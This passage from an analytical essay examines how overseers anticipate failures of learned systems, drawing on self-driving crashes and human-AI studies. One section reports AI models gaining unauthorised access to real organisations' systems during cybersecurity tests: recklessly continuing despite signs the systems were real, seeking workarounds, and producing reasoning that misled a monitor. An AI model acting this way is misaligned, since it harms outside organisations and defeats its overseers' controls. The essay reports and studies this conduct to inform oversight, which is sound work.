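| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
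| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross the road, although she was crossing it the whole time. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not consider pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

When the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, another written rule held back the brakes for one second. Uber added this delay because it worried false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. Uber relied on the operator to step in, but the software gave her no alert when the delay began. The car travelled about 60 feet during that second. By then the software could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and its design did not allow maximum braking just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator had been streaming a television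 show on her phone and had looked up only about a second before the crash.

Uber's system also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever it was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The crash happened in conditions the system was designed to handle. The road was dry, the car was on a mapped route that Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times, and Uber allowed testing at night. The software reported no fault, but nineteen minutes earlier it had warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she had taken control within three seconds.

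Uber could fix the written rules directly. It changed the software to keep an object's history when the label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even if it can't avoid a collision. The changing labels are harder to explain, because the log records when each label changed but not which features of a woman with a bicycle made the software choose "vehicle" at one moment and "bicycle" at another.

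### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, then moved forward again and dragged her about 20 feet.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines several timelines from an investigation that Cruise commissioned after one of its robotaxis hit a pedestrian whom another car had just struck. The robotaxi had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute. It accelerated while she crossed its lane because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The paths it predicted for her and the other car could meet, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. After the other car hit her, the robotaxi tracked her only intermittently. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds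 before it hit her, and immediate braking would have avoided the impact. The robotaxi sent a braking command about half a second after she landed, in response to an obstacle it had not identified.

Exponent, an engineering firm, concluded that a human driver would probably not have avoided the initial impact. According to its analysis, which Cruise (2024) released in redacted form, the taxi moved a second time because its software had misjudged the pedestrian's position and so registered a side collision, although the taxi had hit her with its front bumper.

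Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose between staying still and pulling over based on factors such as the point of impact and apparent severity. Pulling over can be sensible after a minor side collision because it clears the road, but it was the wrong response with a person under the car. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error the software did not register this as a place to stop. The taxi moved again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, before remote staff could assess what had happened.

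A much simpler check limited the harm. The pedestrian's body obstructed a rear wheel, and when the software detected that this wheel was not turning like the others, it switched to a restricted mode and stopped the taxi. Otherwise the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software never identified them.

Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the narrow sense. The redactions make it hard to tell how much of the position error came from learned parts and how much from hand-written ones. Even so, Cruise described the dangerous situation briefly, as a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path, and wrote an update that would have kept the taxi stationary.

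This was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise vehicle in more than five million miles. Cruise estimated that without the update, the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles, or one to ten such collisions per 100 million miles. The estimate gives an overseer a rough rate, but Cruise made it only after it had learned from the accident which situation to search for.

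### Waymo and school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. Michigan Public reported that by early December 2025, the Austin school district had documented 19 cases of driverless Waymo taxis illegally passing its buses. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo attributed such incidents partly to a software problem that could make a car slow down or stop for a bus and then continue. Waymo updated the software on 17 November, but the district reported five more incidents later that month. In December, the company issued a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles.

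The problem continued after the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car with no passengers stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. These findings are preliminary.

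In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman takes the continuing incidents as evidence that the recall did not fully fix the problem. They could also be evidence that learned behaviour is harder to repair than a faulty line of code. But the January incident is weak evidence of this, because the car had stopped correctly before a person gave it the wrong answer.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus during the same stop. None of the Austin incidents involved a collision, and Waymo's chief safety officer said he was confident that its cars were safer than human drivers around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). To test his claim, researchers would need to know how many stopped buses Waymo cars and human drivers each encountered and how many they passed illegally.

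### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may first send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service.

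Its remote staff could not keep up with requests, much like a controller that has reached its maximum correction. Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute. At 18 requests a minute, most cars get an answer quickly. At 30, the queue grows by 10 every minute, so after 10 minutes 100 cars are waiting and a new request takes five minutes to answer. The procedure had worked in smaller power cuts, presumably because demand had stayed within the staff's capacity.

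Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative told city officials that stalled cars had got in the way of emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". He declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross intersections with dark traffic signals more decisively. This should reduce the queue, but it also removes some human checks.

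### Agents that treated real systems as simulated

Software agents can also act on false assumptions about their situation. In September 2026, the AI developer Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. All four occurred during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. In each test, the model's task was to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet.

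In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository and later accessed a real security company's database. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of the incidents in July. At the time, Anthropic considered them closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning regularly described the real internet as a simulation. It later decided it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

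To test the earlier explanation, Anthropic's researchers showed the results of Mythos 5's actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised only about 1% as signs of the real internet. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the rest. The model could therefore recognise most of the evidence, but it interpreted that evidence differently after working for a long time on the assumption that the systems were simulated.

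This resembles the Cruise crash, in which the software responded reasonably to a situation that did not exist. Attacking the target was right in the simulation, just as pulling over may be right after a minor side collision.

Misreading the situation only partly explains what Mythos 5 did. When the researchers replayed one point in the transcript with stronger signs of a real system, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45%, the same share as before. Telling it plainly that the system was real stopped it from uploading the software by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless as well as biased in its reasoning.

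The model's own recent actions also seemed to make it more likely to continue what it was doing. A reminder to stay within the permitted systems stopped the model in 90% of replays when placed immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when placed three steps earlier.

In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target. An unreleased research model ran many tests and wrongly concluded that it was connected to a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most replays it carried on. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

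Such incidents appear to be rare. Anthropic found the first three among roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. They involved six test runs, or about one in 23,500. A later scan, which started with 481 million transcripts of many kinds, found no further cases of similar severity. But in a simulated test that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. In the failure-rate formula, P(x) can be tiny for an input on which F(x) is close to 1, so a low overall rate is weak evidence of what the system will do if that input occurs.

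Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed the risk of misbehaviour this severe, partly because none had combined mixed signs of whether the environment was real or simulated with a task that had no permitted solution. One new monitor that reads models' reasoning would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's persuasive reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

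### Stopping or carrying on

Engineers can program a controller to stop or return control when it meets a condition it can't handle. Uber's software disengaged this way 19 minutes before the Tempe crash. A learned model usually produces an output even in unfamiliar conditions, and the rest of the system may act on it. The car in Tempe kept driving as its software made a series of wrong predictions. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions in one test.

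The contrast has exceptions on both sides. Engineered automation can keep going after it loses an input. The Boeing 737-300, for example, continues its descent when it loses the glideslope signal above 1,500 feet. Waymo's cars, which use learned models, stopped for the school bus and at some dark signals, and requested help. The Cruise taxi stopped when its wheels turned at different speeds.

Whether a system stops seems to depend less on whether it is learned than on whether any part of it detects the problem. Designers can write triggers for known problems, such as a dark traffic light or a wheel that doesn't turn properly, and for signs of uncertainty in the learned part. In Tempe, the software changed its label for one object repeatedly over four seconds, a clear sign that it had not identified the object reliably. A written rule could have slowed the car for that reason alone, but such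 a rule would not help when a model is consistently wrong with high confidence.

The way a car stops after a problem can also be dangerous. Self-driving companies use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable stop a car should reach after a problem. Koopman points out that, despite its name, this condition need not carry the lowest possible risk. The Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian while moving to such a stop, and stationary Waymo cars blocked emergency vehicles during the power cut.

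A system that hands control back to a person needs someone ready to take it. Uber's operator was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, the remote worker in Michigan gave a wrong answer, and Waymo's staff could not keep up with requests during the power cut. Bainbridge described these problems in industrial plants in 1983, and replacing engineered automation with learned automation does not remove them.

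### Are these systems too immature to use?

*Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) argued that companies were deploying learned systems too early. Cummings distinguishes bottom-up reasoning, which interprets sensor data, from top-down reasoning, which uses expectations and experience to fill in missing information. A person who sees a stop sign half covered by leaves can infer the rest. Cummings argued that machine learning lacked this ability, so it suited tasks with little uncertainty, such as keeping a car in its lane, but was brittle elsewhere. She doubted that developers could fix this by collecting more examples, because new sensors and conditions would keep producing situations the examples didn't cover.

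The crashes give her argument some support. A person who saw a car hit a pedestrian a few feet away would not assume she had ceased to exist when she disappeared from view, but the Cruise taxi behaved almost as though she had. The Anthropic incidents fit her argument less well. Mythos 5 did use expectations to interpret what it observed, but it expected a simulation so persistently that it explained away evidence it could otherwise recognise. Giving a system top-down reasoning can therefore create a different kind of failure.

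Cummings also warned against treating a successful demonstration as proof that a technology is ready. She recommended clear criteria for maturity and cited NASA's nine-level technology readiness scale, where level 9 means proven in operation. She rated conventional software too, putting the control software of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner at level 5 or 6, even though earlier versions of the aircraft had flown for more than fifty years. Maturity in this sense depends on how well developers have tested a system, whether people wrote its behaviour or it learned from data.

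Defenders of self-driving cars can reply that crash rates matter more than how a car reasons. People also made serious mistakes in these cases. A distracted operator failed to brake in Tempe, a human driver hit the pedestrian in San Francisco and fled, and five other vehicles passed the Austin school bus. A car with strange weaknesses could still be safer overall if it avoided enough ordinary human errors. Waymo's experience is also evidence against calling all self-driving technology immature. By December 2025 its cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver, and the company says its record shows it is improving road safety.

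Waymo's statement doesn't include the number of crashes or injuries, so its mileage figure can't be turned into a crash or injury rate. A fair comparison needs those rates for both Waymo cars and human drivers on similar roads. The record is also still growing. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reported that the NTSB was investigating a separate case in which a Waymo car hit a pedestrian.

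Even an accurate crash rate can leave overseers unprepared for particular situations. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and other incidents involving test cars in autonomous mode. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and the test car hit a bent post in one and a parked car in another. A reader of that list could reasonably have concluded that Uber's cars rarely caused collisions, but the list included nothing about pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

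## Can people anticipate where a learned system will fail?

When a system has no written envelope, its overseers must infer where it fails from the cases they have seen, as a reader of Uber's incident list would have had to. Psychologists call the picture they form of the system a mental model. Researchers usually test mental models by showing people some of an AI system's successes and failures, then asking them to predict its next answers or bet on them.

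### Learning an error boundary

In *Beyond accuracy*, a 2019 study of people working with AI advice, Gagan Bansal and colleagues define a system's error boundary as the line between the inputs it gets right and those it gets wrong. They used a game to test whether people could learn where that boundary lay. Objects of different shapes, sizes and colours passed along an assembly line, and an AI adviser called Marvin judged whether each was defective. A player could accept Marvin's answer or press a button to compute the right one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing, so accepting was worthwhile only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right.

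The defects followed a random rule, so players could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong, for example on every small circle. Players saw the result of each choice. The researchers hired 25 people online for each version of the game.

On average, players' choices improved with practice. One player, whose Marvin was wrong about small circles, first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. They made most of their wrong decisions in the first half of the game, and eventually worked out that colour didn't matter.

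Players earned less when Marvin's errors followed two rules, such as "red squares and small circles", instead of one. They also generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, which increased the number of possible rules. The researchers then made Marvin's errors less consistent. The table adds the average result of accepting Marvin's answer, calculated from the payoffs.

| Marvin's error rate on objects that fit the rule | Error rate on other objects | Average result of accepting, objects that fit | Average result of accepting, other objects |
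|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent |

In the first three versions, the share of players who made the best choice rose towards 100%. In the last version, where Marvin could be wrong about any object, it stayed close to 50%. This may be partly because players in that version had less to gain from learning the rule. The researchers also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who were not trying, so the results probably overstate how well people in general learn.

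An error boundary can also look random because the overseer can't see the variable that matters, as with the Therac-25's hidden counter.

### When an update moves the errors

Developers regularly replace a learned system with a more accurate version. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that this can make the system's users worse off. The paper calls an update compatible if the new version still gets right what the old version got right.

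Suppose Marvin is wrong about 10 objects in every 100, all of them small circles, and a player has learned to compute those and accept the rest. The player earns 4 cents for each of the 90 right answers accepted, or 360 cents. An update then halves the errors to 5 in 100, but they are now all large squares. A player who hasn't noticed still computes the small circles and accepts 85 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Earnings fall to 260 cents, even though Marvin's accuracy has risen from 90% to 95%. A player who learned the new pattern would earn 380 cents.

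Bansal and colleagues found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. They propose a training method that adds a penalty for errors the previous version did not make, which lets developers choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility.

### Generalising from one answer to another

Chatbot users face many more kinds of task than Marvin's players did, and have to guess how well the model will do on most of them. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, describe these guesses with a "human generalization function". It takes one question, the model's answer to it, and a second question, and returns the probability a person assigns to the model answering the second question correctly.

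The researchers collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard test collections. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw a model's answer to another question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates, so the researchers searched for pairs more likely to change them. Whether people revised their estimates was fairly predictable. A small language model trained on the examples predicted it from the text with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a simple method that used only whether the answer shown was right.

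People's guesses about where a model will fail affect which questions they ask it, and therefore P(x) in the failure-rate formula. A better model gets more questions right, but it may lead people to ask more questions it can't answer.

In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, and a stronger model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each kind. The user correctly judges that the weaker model can do only arithmetic, gives it only those questions, and gets 100 right answers. After seeing the stronger model do multivariable calculus, the user gives it all 300 questions and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The share of right answers falls from 100% to 67%, although the stronger model can answer everything the weaker one can. The user is worse off with the stronger model if a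 wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight language models by comparing the models' answers with predictions of what people would expect from them. They scored the match under different penalties for trusting a wrong answer. GPT-4 scored best (0.569) for a user who would rely on any answer that seemed more than 50% likely to be right. For a user who required 99% confidence, GPT-4 scored worst (0.379) and the much smaller Alpaca scored best (0.392).

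This reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people would doubt the model, on average, on the questions it gets wrong. They would give both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of being right on those questions, and the two figures differ by only about one percentage point. GPT-4 gets fewer questions wrong, but this barely affects its score. The researchers also predicted people's expectations from a single earlier answer and did not observe anyone using the models. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rankings are out of date, but the arithmetic of the two-model example applies to any model.

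### Judging AI by what people find hard

People guess wrongly partly because they expect AI to find the same things hard as they do. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) calls this "human projection". The study used 414 school mathematics problems, on which ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right and people 67%. A problem's difficulty for people was not correlated with ChatGPT's success on it. But the 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's results expected it to do worse on problems that people found harder. This effect was about half as strong as it was among another 222 participants, who predicted the results of a randomly chosen person. A failure on an easy problem also lowered participants' expectations more than a failure on a hard one.

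In another experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or an AI system. People got 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones right, while the AI system got 66% of each right. Participants saw whether each choice succeeded, then chose who should do a final set of problems. The best choice was to give the AI system only the hard ones. When the system had a name and a human-like manner, 55% of participants did this and 34% gave it all the problems. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 73% made the best choice and 15% gave it all the problems.

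Giving the AI system every problem would have resulted in 66% correct answers, compared with 72% for the best split, so the mistake did not lower accuracy much. The evidence participants saw was also noisy. Someone who tried the person and the AI system 15 times each on easy problems would have about a 30% chance of seeing the AI system do at least as well. Noise doesn't explain why the black-box group did better, though, because its members had the same chance of being misled.

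*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI system's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence against this. People with this expectation will tend to judge a system as good or bad overall, which gives them little help in deciding which cases to check.

### Do easy errors destroy trust?

If people expect AI to find the same things hard as they do, an error on an easy case should damage their trust more than an error on a difficult one. Madhavan and colleagues (2006) found this in two target-detection experiments with an automated aid. People whose aid made errors on easy cases trusted it less, and disagreed with it more on difficult cases, than people whose aid failed only on difficult ones. This reduced their overall performance. The aid's missed targets and false alarms had similar effects.

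*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) reports a smaller effect. Participants watched image sequences in which an AI system had to highlight people near railway tracks. Missing someone who was barely visible lowered the system's rating by about 30 points, and missing someone easy to see lowered it by about 12 points more. The extra penalty may reflect danger as well as surprise, because people who are hard to see are often further away and a train might still have time to brake.

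*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, found no clear difference in willingness to use an AI tool between people who saw it fail on easy tasks and people who saw it fail on hard ones. The 577 participants saw ten attempts by the tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. It failed on one, three or five of them, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment was designed to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so it could have missed a smaller one. Errors on easy diagrams did lower participants' survey ratings of how useful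 they expected AI to be.

Bids also changed little with the number of errors. To a participant who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, using it would be worth 45 cents if the demonstration had one error in ten and 25 cents if it had five. Average bids fell only from 27 to 21 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have expected worse results than in the demonstration, but they still seem to have underused clear information about its failure rate.

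Anthis and colleagues suggest that how people use a tool is affected by whether its error pattern matches their expectations and how clearly they can see that pattern. In the diagram experiment, the errors followed a visible pattern and the examples appeared roughly in order of difficulty, which may explain why errors on easy diagrams did so little damage. The researchers propose testing this with errors that are harder to predict.

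Trusting a system too little can be as harmful as trusting it too much. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. The mistakes were equally useless as answers, but some were more reasonable than others. For instance, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, explaining where to install one is a more reasonable mistake than recommending a brand of baby food. Among parents who saw mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw more reasonable mistakes. Most of the chatbot's answers were in fact very useful.

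### Following a model into error

Overseers often see a model's answer before they have formed their own view. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues studied the effect on 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some with GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 after a short introduction to writing prompts. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, such as developing new product ideas, AI users worked 25% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality, according to Business Data Solutions' summary (2026).

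Another task looked about as difficult, but the researchers had designed it so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Solving it required combining a spreadsheet with interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants reached the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI. On average, about 35% of answers were wrong with AI, more than double the 15.5% without it.

The consultants' general skill did not protect them from GPT-4's errors, but they had little chance to learn where it failed. Because this result comes from a single task chosen to defeat the model, it also doesn't show how often consultants would meet such a task at work. Digital Data Design Institute's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) notes that a journal published the study only in March 2026, but the working paper appeared in September 2023, so its results for GPT-4 are weak evidence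 of what current models can do.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also found that people tend to follow a system's wrong answers. It examined 122 questions on which an AI system had low confidence, the ones a developer would most want to send to a person. The system got 46 right and 76 wrong. Its help raised people's accuracy on the questions it got right but brought no meaningful gain on the others. When people saw its wrong answers directly, they adopted them more often than not. The system's low confidence correctly marked these questions as risky, but showing people its answers removed part of the benefit of sending them the questions.

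### Endsley's five ironies

Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, extended Bainbridge's ironies of automation to learned systems in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023). The experiments support some of her five ironies better than others.

**AI is still not that intelligent.** Endsley argued that AI handles new situations poorly, so people must still compensate for its mistakes. Her examples concern the first version of ChatGPT and are out of date, but the irony also applies to more capable systems. A very capable system is still difficult to oversee if it occasionally makes serious mistakes, as some self-driving cars and software agents have.

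Endsley argues that the more intelligent and adaptive an AI is, the less people understand it. The work of Bansal and colleagues supports the claim about adaptation, because an update can make a user's correct mental model wrong. But many models stay fixed between updates, so they don't change constantly as Endsley describes. The claim about intelligence is less certain. Players working with Marvin had trouble with complicated or inconsistent error patterns, and a more capable system could have a simpler pattern than a less capable one.

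**The more capable the AI, the worse people compensate for its shortcomings.** Endsley argues that people pay less attention to a system that usually works and judge their own awareness poorly. She cites an analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites evidence that unreliable AI advice can make people three times less accurate but twice as confident. The consultants also failed to compensate for GPT-4's error. However, none of this evidence compares how well people compensate for weaker and stronger versions of the same system, which a proper test of this claim would require.

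**The more intelligent the AI, the harder it is to know its limits and when to use it.** The comparison by Vafa and colleagues is the closest test of this irony. It contradicts the irony for users who can tolerate mistakes, since GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, and supports it only slightly for users who need near certainty. Endsley herself distinguishes uses by risk, saying in an interview for the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes* that people can live with a bad film recommendation and that the problems start in high-risk industrial settings.

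**The more naturally AI communicates, the harder it is to judge its trustworthiness.** Dreyfuss and Raux provide the best evidence for this, because they changed how human the system seemed without changing its accuracy. More than twice as many people gave every task to the human-like version as to the other version. But both versions solved the same mathematics problems, so the experiment does not test Endsley's more specific concern that fluent text hides the source and quality of information.

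### Can practice solve the problem?

People may need time to learn where a system fails. Drivers learn the faults of an old car, and players learned to avoid Marvin's mistakes within one session. Most of the experiments with language models gave people only a few examples, so the results may understate what a regular user could learn.

Practice helps most when people find out whether each answer was right. Marvin's players found out immediately, but many overseers find out late or never. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants saw only the results of their own choices, so someone who stopped giving the AI system a certain kind of problem also stopped learning how well it handled such problems.

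People also need to see enough failures to recognise a pattern. Suppose a system always fails on one kind of case, which makes up 1 in 1,000 of its tasks. A user who gives it 20 tasks each working day would give it about 2,500 in six months and see two or three such failures on average. That might be too few to find the common cause, even if the user noticed them all. There is about an 8% chance that the user would see none and conclude that the system was reliable.

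A user can learn where a system fails only if the system stays the same during that time. If its developer releases a new version every six months, the user may have to start again just as the pattern of failures is becoming clear. A company can help by keeping a fixed version for important work, or by listing the kinds of case that a new version handles worse. New instructions or settings can also change where errors occur, so the company would need to control those too.

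Long practice may even make overseers worse at their job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument about fading skills and attention to people who supervise software agents. When an agent repeatedly asks for permission to continue, its user may start approving requests without reading them closely. Experienced programmers sometimes assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. This is a position paper that draws on studies of varying strength, so it does not establish how quickly overseers decline. Its recommendations include deliberate pauses during an agent's work, rotating overseers, and regular practice of the underlying skill.

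Overseers could also be told the failure pattern instead of having to discover it. Madhavan and colleagues recommended giving operators specific information about an aid's limits. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists experiments with several kinds of warning, from a general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes to descriptions of the situations in which a system tends to fail. Unlike a general notice, a specific description can give users a reason to check one answer rather than another, but somebody must first find the pattern.

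Few researchers have directly compared how well people predict the failures of learned systems and engineered automation. Marvin's errors followed rules that the researchers had set, so the results should apply to any system with the same error pattern, however it was built. Professional pilots also misjudge engineered automation, as their surprises in the cockpit show. A direct test would give similar people a written program and a learned model with the same task, error rate and feedback, then ask them to predict individual failures. The test would also need to include training, because an instructor can teach a pilot the altitude below which an autopilot disconnects, but nobody yet has a similar rule for many failures of learned systems.

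## Can measurement predict the failures that people miss?

A person can study only a few of a model's answers, but a computer can compare thousands and may find patterns that people miss. Researchers have therefore trained models called assessors to predict whether another model will succeed on a particular case. An overseer could then check the cases with the lowest predicted chance of success.

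### General scales

Someone who knows that a question needs advanced chemistry, and that a model is weak in chemistry, can predict that the model will probably fail. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, automated this kind of reasoning. They wrote 18 scales for rating the demands of a question. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it contains, because getting ten easy sums all right is harder than getting one right. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more, with a description and examples for each level.

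GPT-4o used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing tests. On a sample of questions, its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models and plotted each model's success against each kind of demand. They define a model's ability on a scale as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands can both predict a failure and give a reason for it. For example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales would probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low.

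As a rule of thumb, the share of people worldwide who would succeed also falls by a fixed factor with each step up a scale. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) replaces this rule with estimates based on people's actual results.

To predict success on individual questions, the researchers trained an assessor for each model. It takes a question's 18 ratings, plus a rating of how hard the answer is to guess, and calculates the probability that the model will answer correctly. They compared these assessors with a language model they had trained to predict success directly from the question's text. The table gives each method's AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

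The last column is a constructed example. A model gives 1,000 answers, 150 of them wrong, and an overseer checks the 200 that the ratings-based assessor scores as least likely to be right. The calculation assumes that the assessor's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

| Questions | AUC, demand ratings | AUC, question text | Wrong answers found in 200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
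| Similar to the assessor's training questions | 0.84 | 0.84 | about 90 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | about 85 |
| From entirely new tests | 0.75 | 0.69 | about 70 |
| Chosen at random, with no assessor | 0.50 | 0.50 | 30 |

The assessor needs only the question, so it can make its prediction before the model answers. With its help, an overseer would find at least twice as many errors, but would still miss about 60 errors even on familiar questions. The assessor predicts failure rates better than individual failures. Its average calibration error was 0.01 on familiar questions and 0.04 on new tests.

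Predictions worsened more for reasoning models than for other models as the questions became less familiar. The AUC for GPT-4o fell from 0.88 on familiar questions to 0.83 on new tests, while the AUC for the reasoning model o1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the tests contained too few very hard questions to show where the strongest models fail. The tests covered only text, and o1 was among the newest models tested, so the figures may not hold for current models.

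### Signals inside the model

An assessor that uses only the question has no information about how the model processes it. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained simple formulas, called linear probes, that use a model's internal activity to predict whether it will solve a problem. The probes use the activity after the model has read the problem but before it starts to answer. Earlier probes by Lugoloobi and Russell had instead predicted how hard people find a problem.

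The researchers tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort, on three sets of mathematics problems. They counted a problem as solved if the most common of five answers was right.

| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | AUC, linear probe | AUC, small neural network | AUC, question length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
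| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.46 |

As the model reasoned more, it solved more problems, but the linear probe became worse at predicting which ones it would miss. This may be because success depended more on reasoning that the model had not yet written. The small neural network still reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information seems to remain in a form that the linear probe cannot use. On a related task, predicting how often the model would solve each of a set of competition problems, the neural network did worse than the linear probe at every level of effort.

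More reasoning also widened the gap between what is hard for the model and what is hard for people. The rank correlation between human difficulty and the probe's prediction of difficulty for the model fell from about 0.65 at low effort to 0.45 at high effort. Human standards of difficulty may therefore become less useful to overseers as models reason for longer.

Because the probes work before the model answers, they can warn of a likely failure in time to avoid it, as well as show where failures are likely. Lugoloobi and colleagues used them to choose which of several models should answer each question. On one set of mathematics problems, this matched the accuracy of the best single model at 70% lower cost.

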